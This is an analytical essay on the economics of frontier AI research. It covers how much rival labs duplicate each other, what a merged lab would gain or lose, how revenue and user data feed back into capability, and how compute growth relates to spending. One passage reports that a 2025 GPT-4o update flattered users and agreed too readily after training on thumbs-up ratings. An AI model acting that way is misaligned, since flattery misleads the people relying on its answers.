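### The duplication exponent

Economists who study growth describe the amount of duplication with a single number. It belongs to a family of models that Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed because earlier theories predicted that more research would bring faster growth, and the history of industrial countries didn't fit that prediction. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, use a version that can be written like this:

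new ideas per year = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^φ

*R* is research spending, *A* is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if the easy ideas have been found. The duplication exponent λ lies between 0 and 1. Doubling research spending doubles the number of new ideas if λ is 1, but yields only 41 percent more if λ is 0.5. Jones and Williams call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and it covers both accidental duplication and deliberate races. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same kind of equation to AI, where *A* is the efficiency of training algorithms.

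Five equal budgets yield 5^λ times as much as one. The last column of the table shows how much overlap would produce that result if repeated experiments were the only cause. It assumes that each laboratory runs 100 experiments, some identical at all five and the rest unique to it.

| λ | Yield of five budgets, compared with one | Yield per dollar, compared with one budget | Experiments in every 100 that all five repeat |
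|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3.3 | 67% | 41 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 45% | 69 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 38% | 77 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 28% | 90 |

With 69 shared experiments, for example, the five laboratories run 69 + 5 × 31 = 224 different experiments, 2.2 times as many as one laboratory. The fifth laboratory's budget adds even less than these averages suggest. When λ is 0.5, it adds only 24 percent of what the first achieved.

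Estimates of λ vary widely. Jones and Williams argue that it is at least about 0.5 for the American economy, because extra research seems to earn high returns, which would be impossible if most of it were duplication. In their model, λ equals the return on research multiplied by research's share of output and divided by productivity growth. Using deliberately low values of 30 percent for the return and 2.2 percent for the share, and productivity growth of 1.25 percent, they get 0.53. They also cite an estimate of about 0.2 by the economist Samuel Kortum, but doubt it, partly because it relies on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the 20th century.

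Figures for software are mostly assumptions. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a λ of 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another. Five equal budgets would yield 1.9 times as much as one if λ is 0.4, but only 1.25 times as much if it is 0.14.

λ is hard to estimate directly because the history of a technology can mostly be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to the rate at which further improvements get harder. *GATE* takes this ratio to be 1.25 and λ to be 0.4, which gives a rate of 0.32. A λ of 0.8 and a rate of 0.64 would fit the same history equally well but would imply far less duplication. The ratio is also uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) puts it at 0.825 for computer chess, where the data are best, but gives a 90 percent interval of 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning.

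The five developers' research compute was about 3.7 times OpenAI's. If we take 0.5 as a rough middle value, it would yield 1.9 times as much as OpenAI's alone. Their 23 percent of the world's compute would then yield as much as about 12 percent would without duplication.

That calculation probably overstates the waste, because it attributes all of the diminishing returns to rivalry. A single laboratory with five times the budget would also have diminishing returns, because its own teams would repeat each other's work and it would have a limited number of promising experiments to run at once. If λ is 0.5 purely because rivals repeat each other's experiments, the five laboratories could produce up to 2.2 times as much by merging, but they would gain nothing if the cause is purely that good experiments run out.

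### When only the best result counts

The duplication exponent adds discoveries together, but often a single result sets the frontier. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) analyzes the case in which society benefits only from the best of several parallel projects. In that case, a second laboratory that finds the same training method a month later adds nothing, but a laboratory that finds a better method is valuable even if all the others fail.

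Suppose each laboratory makes one attempt at a new training method. An attempt improves a model's test score by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and follows a normal distribution. The best of *n* attempts then averages

10 + 4 × √(1 − ρ) × *m*

where *m* is 0.56 for two laboratories, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The correlation ρ is 0 if the attempts are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together.

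| Laboratories | Best result, no correlation | Best result, correlation of 0.5 | Best result, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 14.7 | 13.3 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 14.4 | 12.8 |

Even if the laboratories' results are uncorrelated, spending five times as much improves the best result by less than 50 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, the improvement is only 21 percent, and five more laboratories would add less than a percentage point. So the number of laboratories matters less than whether they try different things.

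Dasgupta and Maskin argue that rivals tend to choose projects that are too similar. For example, suppose two laboratories are competing for $1 billion, which they split if both succeed. A familiar approach has a 40 percent chance of working, and if it works for one laboratory it works for both. An unfamiliar approach has an independent 20 percent chance. If both choose the familiar approach, each can expect $200 million. A laboratory that switched to the unfamiliar one could expect only $160 million, so neither switches. Society would benefit if one did, because the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds would rise from 40 to 52 percent.

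### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and xAI and Anthropic followed in February. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that R1 matched o1's performance, presumably at a much lower development cost.

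Rivals caught up with the basic idea in about five months at most, and they could have done so in two ways. They may have learned from OpenAI that the approach worked and then put their effort into reproducing it. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor according to which perhaps 25 organizations could have built one by the end of 1947 just from knowing it was possible. If rivals learned this way, OpenAI paid for most of the exploration and they saved money by coming later.

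The alternative is that several laboratories were already close to the same discovery. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a method similar to DeepSeek's in the same week. Both companies used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check, and neither needed the complicated search methods that many outsiders had suspected were behind o1. The sociologist Robert Merton called simultaneous discoveries "multiples." If this was a multiple, much of the earlier work was duplicated. There would also be more duplication than published work shows, because laboratories that tried the same thing and failed usually don't announce it.

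Frontier models also share a basic design. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) observes that almost all modern deep-learning systems are networks with many parameters, which developers adjust by the same general procedure. Since then, the main developers have also adopted the same sequence of pretraining, instruction training and reinforcement learning. But developers can build similar models and still run different experiments, so we can't infer from this similarity how often they repeat each other's experiments. Estimating the correlation between laboratories would require their experiment logs, including the failures, and these are among their most valuable secrets.

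### How ideas spread

Secrecy would cause more duplication if laboratories kept their secrets better. According to Denain and Wu, a follower can learn from the leaders by reading their publications, listening to rumors, studying how their models behave, or simply finding out that something is possible. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California, where much of the industry is based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

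A follower can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. A developer can, for example, ask Claude to solve programming problems, train on the worked solutions, and skip some of the experiments behind them. Z.ai may have used distillation too, since its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider that very weak evidence, because the public web also contains a lot of text written by Claude.

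If copying saves followers a lot of research, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

Distillation is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead. A student model can learn what Claude already does well, but it needs other sources of improvement to overtake Claude. A leading model's outputs also reveal little about the methods that failed during its development.

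Sharing ideas can make parallel research much more productive. In the example of the 10-point attempts, a single laboratory would advance by 50 points over five rounds of research. If five independent laboratories kept everything secret, each would build only on its own results, and the best would end up about 60 points ahead of where it started. If all five adopted the best method after every round, the frontier would advance by 73 points. These figures assume that copying is instant and free and that gains add up. But if sharing also made the laboratories think alike, so that their attempts had a correlation of 0.8, the frontier would advance by only 60 points, about the same as with secrecy.

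Copying is fast, though not instant. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several tests. The lag for open-weight models overall can't have been longer, since they also include larger models that need more hardware. However, test scores may understate the lag if followers prepare their models for well-known tests, or if distillation passes on answers to common questions better than the ability to handle new ones.

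So a lot of frontier research buys a lead of months rather than a permanent advantage. The money isn't necessarily wasted, because the followers would have much less to copy without the leaders' research.

### What would a merged laboratory gain?

If the five frontier developers had merged their research and kept all their compute, the merged laboratory would have had about 3.7 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, compared with about 1 million at OpenAI. OpenAI would reach that level alone in about 14 months if its compute tripled every year. The merger would bring forward experiments and training runs of a given size by roughly 14 months.

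Dasgupta and Maskin defend parallel research, but they say a single project is better if such advantages of scale outweigh the benefits of diversification. However, the merged laboratory couldn't easily put all its chips into one training run, because the chips are in different places and those from different designers need different software.

The merged laboratory would also avoid repeating failures. If five developers each spend $100 million on the same dead end, a merged laboratory could save $400 million. Publishing failures can prevent some of this waste without a merger. DeepSeek's paper on R1, for instance, described two approaches that hadn't worked. But a developer has little reason to publish a failure when its rivals might otherwise waste money on the same idea.

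### What would it lose?

A failed experiment doesn't prove that an idea is bad, because the team may have made a mistake. Suppose any one team has a 30 percent chance of failing to get a good method working because of bugs or poor settings. Two independent teams would both fail 9 percent of the time, and five would almost never all fail. Some repetition is therefore valuable, although the second attempt provides most of the benefit. Dasgupta and Maskin also distinguish independent confirmation from useless duplication. A merged laboratory could assign two teams to important questions, but the teams would probably share code, data and colleagues, and so might make the same mistakes.

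The merger could also reduce the variety of approaches. DeepSeek had far less compute than the American leaders, which gave it a strong reason to look for efficient methods. According to Epoch AI, it combined three technical improvements to produce the best open pretrained model of its time with a tenth of the compute used for Meta's Llama 3. Managers with plenty of chips might have prioritized that work less. *The road not taken* describes a similar concern about a merger in the American defense industry. The Department of Defense paid for most of the research anyway, so the main worry was that fewer firms would try fewer approaches.

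Dasgupta and Maskin's argument implies that a merged laboratory could in principle try a wider range of methods than the separate laboratories did, since it would gain from diversifying and would benefit whichever of its teams won. In practice, a few executives would choose the projects, and if they misjudged a promising method, researchers couldn't take it to a competitor.

Competitive pressure is harder to judge because it makes developers work faster but can also lead them to release a smaller model early instead of finishing a better one, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition in research increases innovation, while competition in selling existing products reduces it, because lower profits leave less to gain from a new product. A merger would remove both kinds of competition.

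The closest real test is probably Google's merger of its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Google released the first Gemini models eight months later and has stayed near the frontier since. But ChatGPT had just put Google under intense pressure, and its compute was growing quickly, so we can't tell how much of Google's progress came from ending duplicated work. The wider history of AI has the same problem, because budgets, the number of laboratories and the exchange of ideas all grew together. Nobody has seen the effect of changing only the number of laboratories.

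A merged laboratory might also raise less money. Investors back Anthropic partly because it could overtake OpenAI, and Google and Meta have their own reasons not to depend on a competitor's models. But a laboratory without rivals could charge higher prices, which would attract investors. In Loury's model, adding rivals makes each firm spend less but still brings the discovery forward, so a merger would delay it.

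How much the merged laboratory could cut spending without slowing progress depends on why returns to research diminish. If λ is 0.5 and returns diminish only because rivals repeat each other's work, the merged laboratory could match the five separate ones with 45 percent of their combined budget. If returns diminish entirely for other reasons, it would make only 71 percent as much progress with half the combined budget.

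The world could be spending too little on research even if much of that research is duplicated. Jones and Williams calculate that with a λ of 0.5 and an interest rate of 7 percent, the best level of research spending for the American economy would be about 1.7 times the actual level. Inventors receive only part of the value they create, and later researchers build on their work for free, so companies do too little research even though some of it is redundant. With a λ of 0.25, duplication is high enough to roughly offset this underinvestment. The model measures the value of research only by what people can eventually consume, so it leaves out any harm that faster progress in AI might cause.

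## How does money spent on serving users feed back into capability?

At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers used about 2.4 million H100-equivalents to serve users, or 15 percent of the AI compute running worldwide. This compute is separate from the 23 percent that went to research, but some of it probably helped improve later models. Revenue from customers pays for research, and developers can learn from customers' requests where a model fails. But serving customers also takes chips and engineers' time that could go toward the next model.

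### Revenue pays for research

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly revenue from customers can replace investors' money in funding research. In the first half of 2025, its revenue was $1.16 billion, and nearly all of it went on serving users, partner fees and marketing. That left only about $20 million, by the estimates in Tom's Hardware, toward at least $1.2 billion of compute for training, research and internal use. A year later, half-year revenue was $16.29 billion, and about $10.7 billion remained after the same costs, 1.8 times the $5.93 billion of research and internal compute. Anthropic had about $4.50 left for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, up from two cents a year earlier.

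Anthropic also publishes its revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. At $0.40, a developer needs 60 cents from investors for every dollar of compute, before it pays any staff. At $2.08, revenue covers the compute and leaves $1.08 for other costs. But the ratio doesn't measure the profit from serving customers, because total compute spending includes research. If a developer has revenue of $200 million and spends $100 million on compute, $60 million of it for research, halving the research compute would raise the ratio from $2.00 to $2.86 with no change in revenue.

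Anthropic links the rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its compute costs were mostly fixed when demand surged, so the extra revenue came with little extra cost. The ratio falls when a developer has to buy compute at short notice or when new capacity arrives before the demand for it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute, so the ratio was down to about 1.72.

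Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarter-over-quarter revenue growth also fell, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million. If competition keeps pushing prices down, customers will get more of the benefit of better models and developers will have less to spend on research.

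Revenue also attracts capital. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 to $63 billion before costs. The company could hardly have asked investors for that much without the growth in revenue.

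However, a shortage of chips, rather than money, limited Anthropic's research in the middle of 2026. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and thezvi puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion. Another billion dollars of revenue would have bought little extra research that quarter. Revenue helps mainly by letting a developer order capacity for later years, and those orders are a bet on further growth. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments, and raises the possibility that demand for its coding products is close to saturation.

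Some of the customers' money also goes to other frontier developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but they also rent compute to it and resell Claude, Hindustan Times reports. When a business pays for Claude, part of the payment can become profit for Google, which can spend it on DeepMind.

None of this justifies adding the cost of serving customers to the research share. The 23 percent already includes the research funded by customer revenue, so adding the cost of earning that revenue would be another kind of double counting. Only benefits that don't appear as research compute, such as better training data or cheaper chips, are additional to the 23 percent.

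### Moving chips from customers to researchers

A developer that serves millions of people has many chips that it could in principle use for research. At the end of 2025, moving a quarter of the 2.4 million H100-equivalents used for serving to research would have raised the developers' research compute by about 16 percent.

On a small scale, Anthropic already trains models on chips that also serve users. In *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, Albergotti (2025) reported that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in a group of data centers called Project Rainier. Most of the chips served users, but Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused the training during the day, when demand rose.

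Suppose customers need 800,000 chips for 12 busy hours a day and 500,000 for the other 12. Lending researchers the 300,000 chips that customers don't need at night gives them as much compute as 150,000 chips running around the clock, for little more than the cost of electricity. But a training run that needs 30 days of continuous work takes 60 days if it can use the chips only 12 hours a day. The delay matters much more for a flagship model that has to beat a competitor to market than for a batch of small experiments.

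Most AI chips can do both training and inference. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reports that Amazon is developing its Trainium3 chip for both, apparently in place of a separate inference chip. Microsoft designed its Maia 200 for inference, but planned to expand its use first in its Superintelligence Team, which develops advanced models. But different types of chip need different software. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic has built software to spread its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. A developer without such software would find it harder to move work between types of chip.

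Networks are a bigger obstacle. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips have to combine their results at every step. Suppose a step takes ten seconds of calculation and one second of communication. If the network were ten times slower, the step would take 20 seconds instead of 11, and the chips would be idle half the time. Serving is less demanding because a small group of chips can answer a request without communicating with other groups. A company can therefore build a data center for serving with weaker internal links, and may prefer a site with fast connections to customers. Such a data center would be poorly suited to pretraining a frontier model.

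But most research doesn't need one enormous cluster. If final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute, much of the rest goes to experiments that fit on smaller groups of chips. The network therefore limits where a developer can pretrain its flagship model more than how much research the developer can do.

The main limit on moving compute from serving users to research is probably commercial. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned an average of almost $7 for every dollar it spent serving paying customers, so moving $1 billion of compute to research could cost it several billion dollars of revenue. The least profitable customers would bring in less than the average, but the company would also risk more outages and lose business to competitors. In practice, developers can cheaply move only the compute that customers leave idle at night and any new capacity that arrives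 before the demand for it.

### What developers learn from users

OpenAI was using customers' requests to train models before ChatGPT existed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the process. Requests that customers had submitted to earlier models provided a realistic sample of what people want from a model. OpenAI paid people to write good answers to some of these requests and to rank models' answers to others, then trained new models to produce answers that people would rank highly. The paid reviewers preferred the answers of one of these models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

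Coding tools can get the judgments from users too. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), a post by the company, describes how it trains this model on whether programmers accept the suggestions. In the post's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

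0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 percent. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28 percent more often.

This is clear evidence that usage data can improve a product, but weaker evidence that it advances the frontier. Cursor was improving a specialized model at a narrow task and measured success by the same behavior it trained on. Users are also poor judges of difficult work. A programmer can tell immediately whether a suggested line is the one they wanted, but may accept a long program with a hidden security flaw.

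Training on user feedback can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

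Developers also can't train on all of their users' data. Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on business customers' data by default, and much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses, so their highest-paying customers may provide the least training data. Even when a developer can use the data, it learns little from another million conversations if it already has millions of similar ones. It probably gains more from rare failures on hard tasks, which a few thousand expert users might provide.

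Serving users also lets competitors train on a model's answers. Mint's article on the prospectus reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms, probably including other laboratories that train models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion, that is $1.7 to $2.3 billion, though nobody outside the company knows how much of it came from laboratories. Training on Claude's answers helps followers catch up more than it advances the frontier.

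### Orders that pay for better chips

Serving users creates much of the demand that supports the development of better chips, which researchers can then use too. A chip designer has to spend a lot on a new chip before selling any, and a chip factory takes years to build. Both investments are easier to justify when customers have promised to buy in large quantities.

Google's TPU is probably the clearest historical example. Google designed the first version, which it began using in 2015, to serve users through services such as search and translation, and it could only run existing models. That chip led to later versions that could also train models. Google's frontier laboratory now depends on these chips, and Google trained Gemini on them.

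More recent chip orders are harder to attribute to serving. S&P Global reports that Amazon's Trainium chips bring in several billion dollars in annualized revenue, largely because Anthropic committed to using 500,000 of them to train Claude. So research spending also helps fund better chips, and Anthropic might have ordered many of the Trainium chips even with far fewer customers.

The boom also has no clear effect on how fast AI chips improve. Epoch AI says they have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys 3.7 times as much compute after five years. If the boom raised the rate to 35 percent, the same budget would buy 4.5 times as much, about a fifth more than at the historical rate. That gain would be valuable, but it would take years to appear, and meanwhile the boom's orders have pushed up the price of memory and other components.

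### Using AI to do AI research

Developers sell AI agents that write code and run experiments, and their own researchers use the same agents. If the agents speed up research, better products lead to better models, which lead to better products. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to create this feedback loop, which the company calls "closing the loop," and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

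The most impressive figures come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has checked them. Its engineers contributed on average 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint, and Claude now writes most of its code. Rijo adds that the company's warning about "dramatically accelerated" progress is based on internal estimates and expectations for future models.

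Even if these figures are accurate, 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much progress. Suppose writing code takes 40 percent of the time a research project needs, and the rest goes on waiting for experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. If writing code becomes 45 times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes 61 percent as long as before, so research speeds up about 1.6-fold. AI can also write more code than a person would to solve the same problem. Testing new code often takes compute, too. Anthropic's research and internal compute spending grew about fivefold in a year, but the amount of code it could have tested probably grew more.

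The best-known independent test found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with the tasks they could use AI for chosen at random. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

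Those tools were far weaker than the ones available in late 2026. METR, the research organization that ran the study, reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. Some programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the tools look less useful than they were. These studies can't refute Anthropic's figures for late 2026, but they are a good reason not to rely on researchers' own impressions of how much faster they work. No comparable experiment has measured research at a frontier laboratory.

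It's also debatable how much of this benefit comes from serving users. A developer could use an agent internally without ever selling it, and Anthropic's research and internal total already includes the compute for its employees' use of Claude. Customers help by exposing the agent's flaws and paying for fixing them.

### How inference became part of training

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation consist largely of inference, so engineers who make a model cheaper to serve often make its successor cheaper to train. Better efficiency accounts for part of Opus 5.5's lower cost per task, although Anthropic doesn't say how much. If generating attempts takes 60 percent of the compute in a reinforcement-learning run, halving the compute needed to generate text cuts the run's total by 30 percent, and the developer can do 43 percent more of this training on the same chips. A company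 has more reason to pay for such improvements when it also has millions of customers to serve.

Inference can also improve performance directly. If a model solves a hard problem on 20 percent of its attempts, and software can recognize a correct solution, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89 percent of the time. Reasoning at length before answering has a similar effect, since the model can try several approaches and correct some of its mistakes. A developer can therefore advance the frontier by spending more on inference with the same model.

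But not all inference is frontier spending. Most of the compute that serves users repeats things that models can already do. The first successful run shows that the system can solve the problem. Running the same system for ten million more customers may be very useful to them, but it doesn't make the system more capable.

### When customers take compute from research

Despite these benefits, serving users leaves fewer chips for research while chips are scarce. Anthropic says customer demand consistently exceeds its compute, so researchers can't use the chips that are busy answering customers' questions. S&P Global finds that demand also exceeds supply at the large cloud companies, whose own teams need chips as well as their customers.

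Anthropic's third quarter shows how expensive the competition can get. Revenue was $5.4 billion higher than in the second quarter, but the compute bill rose from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, leaving about $1.1 billion of the added revenue for everything else. If most of the new compute served customers, the growth in revenue paid for very little additional research that quarter. Anthropic hopes to replace its costly short-term compute with cheaper capacity of its own, according to Nolan, but much of that won't be available until 2027 or later.

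Demand from customers also raises the cost of research for everyone else. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic most likely caused the 30 percent rise in chip rental prices in early 2026. At those prices, a lab with a fixed budget can rent 23 percent fewer chip-hours. Long contracts protect the largest developers from much of the increase. Universities and smaller labs are more exposed, and some of the research they forgo would also have helped advance the frontier.

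Staff are also scarce, and an engineer who spends a month on a shopping feature isn't improving the next model. The Wall Street Journal reported that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed several other projects. Most of those it named were other products, such as advertising, so this isn't good evidence that research lost people. Some product work, particularly on reliability and cheaper inference, also helps researchers.

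Over a longer period, Anthropic's customers seem to have added more to research than they took away. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the cost of serving paying customers rose by $1.4 billion, while spending on research and internal compute rose by $4.7 billion. Anthropic hardly needed investors' money for that increase, though it may have used some. This result depended on very fast growth and on capacity that Anthropic had ordered more than a year earlier. If a developer's customers pay little, or its growth stalls after it has ordered the chips, serving customers could leave less for research.

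### Which spending on users helps most?

Coding agents sold by frontier developers probably do the most to advance the capability frontier. They bring in a lot of revenue, and software can check much of their work, which makes their failures easier to use in training. Researchers also use these agents in their own work. Selling a frontier model to businesses for other office work also pays for research, but it provides less data and does less to speed up AI development.

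Free chatbots are harder to judge. They use a lot of compute and bring in little money directly, but they provide feedback from hundreds of millions of people, some of whom later pay. Their value to the frontier probably depends more on how many users become paying customers than on the data, because so many of the conversations are alike.

Companies that run open-weight models for their own customers contribute less to frontier capability. Their hardware orders support the chip industry, but frontier developers don't usually receive the revenue or learn what these companies learn from users.

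Shopping assistants and recommender systems are even further from the frontier. Amazon's chief executive says that customers who use its shopping assistant, Rufus, are 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase, according to S&P Global. Rufus may not cause all of that difference, because people who are about to buy something may be more likely to use it. Any profit it brings in helps frontier research only if Amazon spends it there.

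Advertising recommendations probably contribute the least to frontier capability for the compute they use. They contribute mainly through revenue, because advertising pays for most of what Meta does, including its frontier laboratory. If better recommendations earn Meta another $1 billion and it gives $100 million of that to Superintelligence Labs, frontier research gains $100 million. The recommendations also produce records of which videos and advertisements people click on, but training a general model on those records would do little to help it write software or prove theorems.

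## Does total spending overstate how fast the frontier is moving?

Frontier research used only about 23 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so total AI spending greatly overstates how much is spent on it. The total doesn't necessarily overstate how fast research spending is growing. If total spending rises by 70 percent and the research share stays the same, research spending also rises by 70 percent.

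The growth rates differ only when the share changes:

growth factor of research = growth factor of the total × (new share ÷ old share)

Suppose total spending rises from $100 billion to $170 billion in a year.

| Research share | Research spending, first year | Research spending, second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | $20 billion | $34 billion | 70% |
| Rises from 20% to 25% | $20 billion | $42.5 billion | 113% |
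| Falls from 25% to 20% | $25 billion | $34 billion | 36% |

Research spending grows faster than total spending in the second row and more slowly in the third. It would stop growing only if its share of the total fell by 41 percent in a single year.

### Growth in 2025

Hyperscaler capex has grown at a fairly steady 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Frontier developers' compute grew faster than both. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates for the developers, in millions of H100-equivalents. The world figure for 2024 assumes the running stock also tripled.

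| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 3.0-fold |
| All five | 1.46 | 6.13 | 4.2-fold |
| World | 5.3 | 16 | 3.0-fold |

The developers' share therefore rose from about 28 to 38 percent, so growth in the world total understated growth in their compute. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are weak evidence because they rest on guesses. But even if DeepMind had 775,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, the top of Epoch AI's range, the five developers' compute still grew 3.4-fold.

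The developers' research compute may have grown more slowly than their total compute. Research took about 74 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and perhaps 57 percent in 2025. If the same shares of its chips were used for research at the end of each year, its research compute grew 4.5 × 57 ÷ 74, or about 3.5-fold. If research took only half of the compute in 2025, as Epoch AI thinks, the growth was 3.1-fold, almost the same as the world's. So this adjustment shrinks OpenAI's lead over the world's growth rate by at least half and may eliminate it.

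The result could even reverse. By Epoch AI's other method, which starts from OpenAI's cloud bill, the company's total compute grew 3.2-fold but its research compute grew only 2.5-fold. On those figures, the world total overstated the growth of OpenAI's research compute.

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by between 60 and 112 percent in 2025, so it may have grown more slowly or faster than capex. Anthropic's spending on research and internal use grew much faster than capex, rising almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

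There is no comparable history for the other three developers. If all five used 74 percent of their compute for research in 2024, as OpenAI did, and 60 percent in 2025, their research compute grew 3.4-fold and its share of world compute rose from 20 to 23 percent. That share would have stayed flat only if research had taken 84 percent of the developers' compute in 2024. That seems too high for companies that already had hundreds of millions of users between them, so the share probably rose a little.

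### From dollars to compute

Compute can triple while capex grows 70 percent because each dollar buys more computing power every year. Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar of hardware has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023 (90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent). Much of this growth comes from newer chips, whose performance has risen faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but is about 200 times as fast.

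Epoch AI's quarterly figures for chip purchases add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63 percent. The chips bought in 2025 also provided 91 percent more performance per dollar, so they supplied 3.1 times as much compute as those bought in 2024 (1.63 × 1.91). Epoch AI elsewhere puts the growth at 2.7-fold, but that figure is for installed chips rather than chips sold.

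The longer trends are also consistent with each other. Spending growth of 70 percent and price-performance growth of 49 percent imply that new compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for the period since 2024.

But price-performance improves unevenly. It rose by only 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With capex growing by 70 percent, new compute would grow 1.8-fold in a year like the first period and 3.4-fold in a year like the second, so capex growth alone is a poor guide to compute growth in any one year.

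In 2026, spending growth sped up while compute growth slowed. Third-quarter capex was 83 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Business Standard's figures. Epoch AI found that the world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in its earlier estimate. More expensive memory explains some of this, and a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so some of the money spent in 2026 won't provide compute until 2028. The slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, as Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Epoch AI also notes that the evidence for a further slowdown in new compute since 2024 isn't statistically significant.

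The price-performance estimate covers accelerators but not the servers and buildings around them. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

### From compute to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

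| Date | Best score so far | Model |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 136.6 | o1-mini |
| December 2024 | 142.7 | o1 |
| August 2025 | 150.0 | GPT-5 |
| December 2025 | 155.1 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
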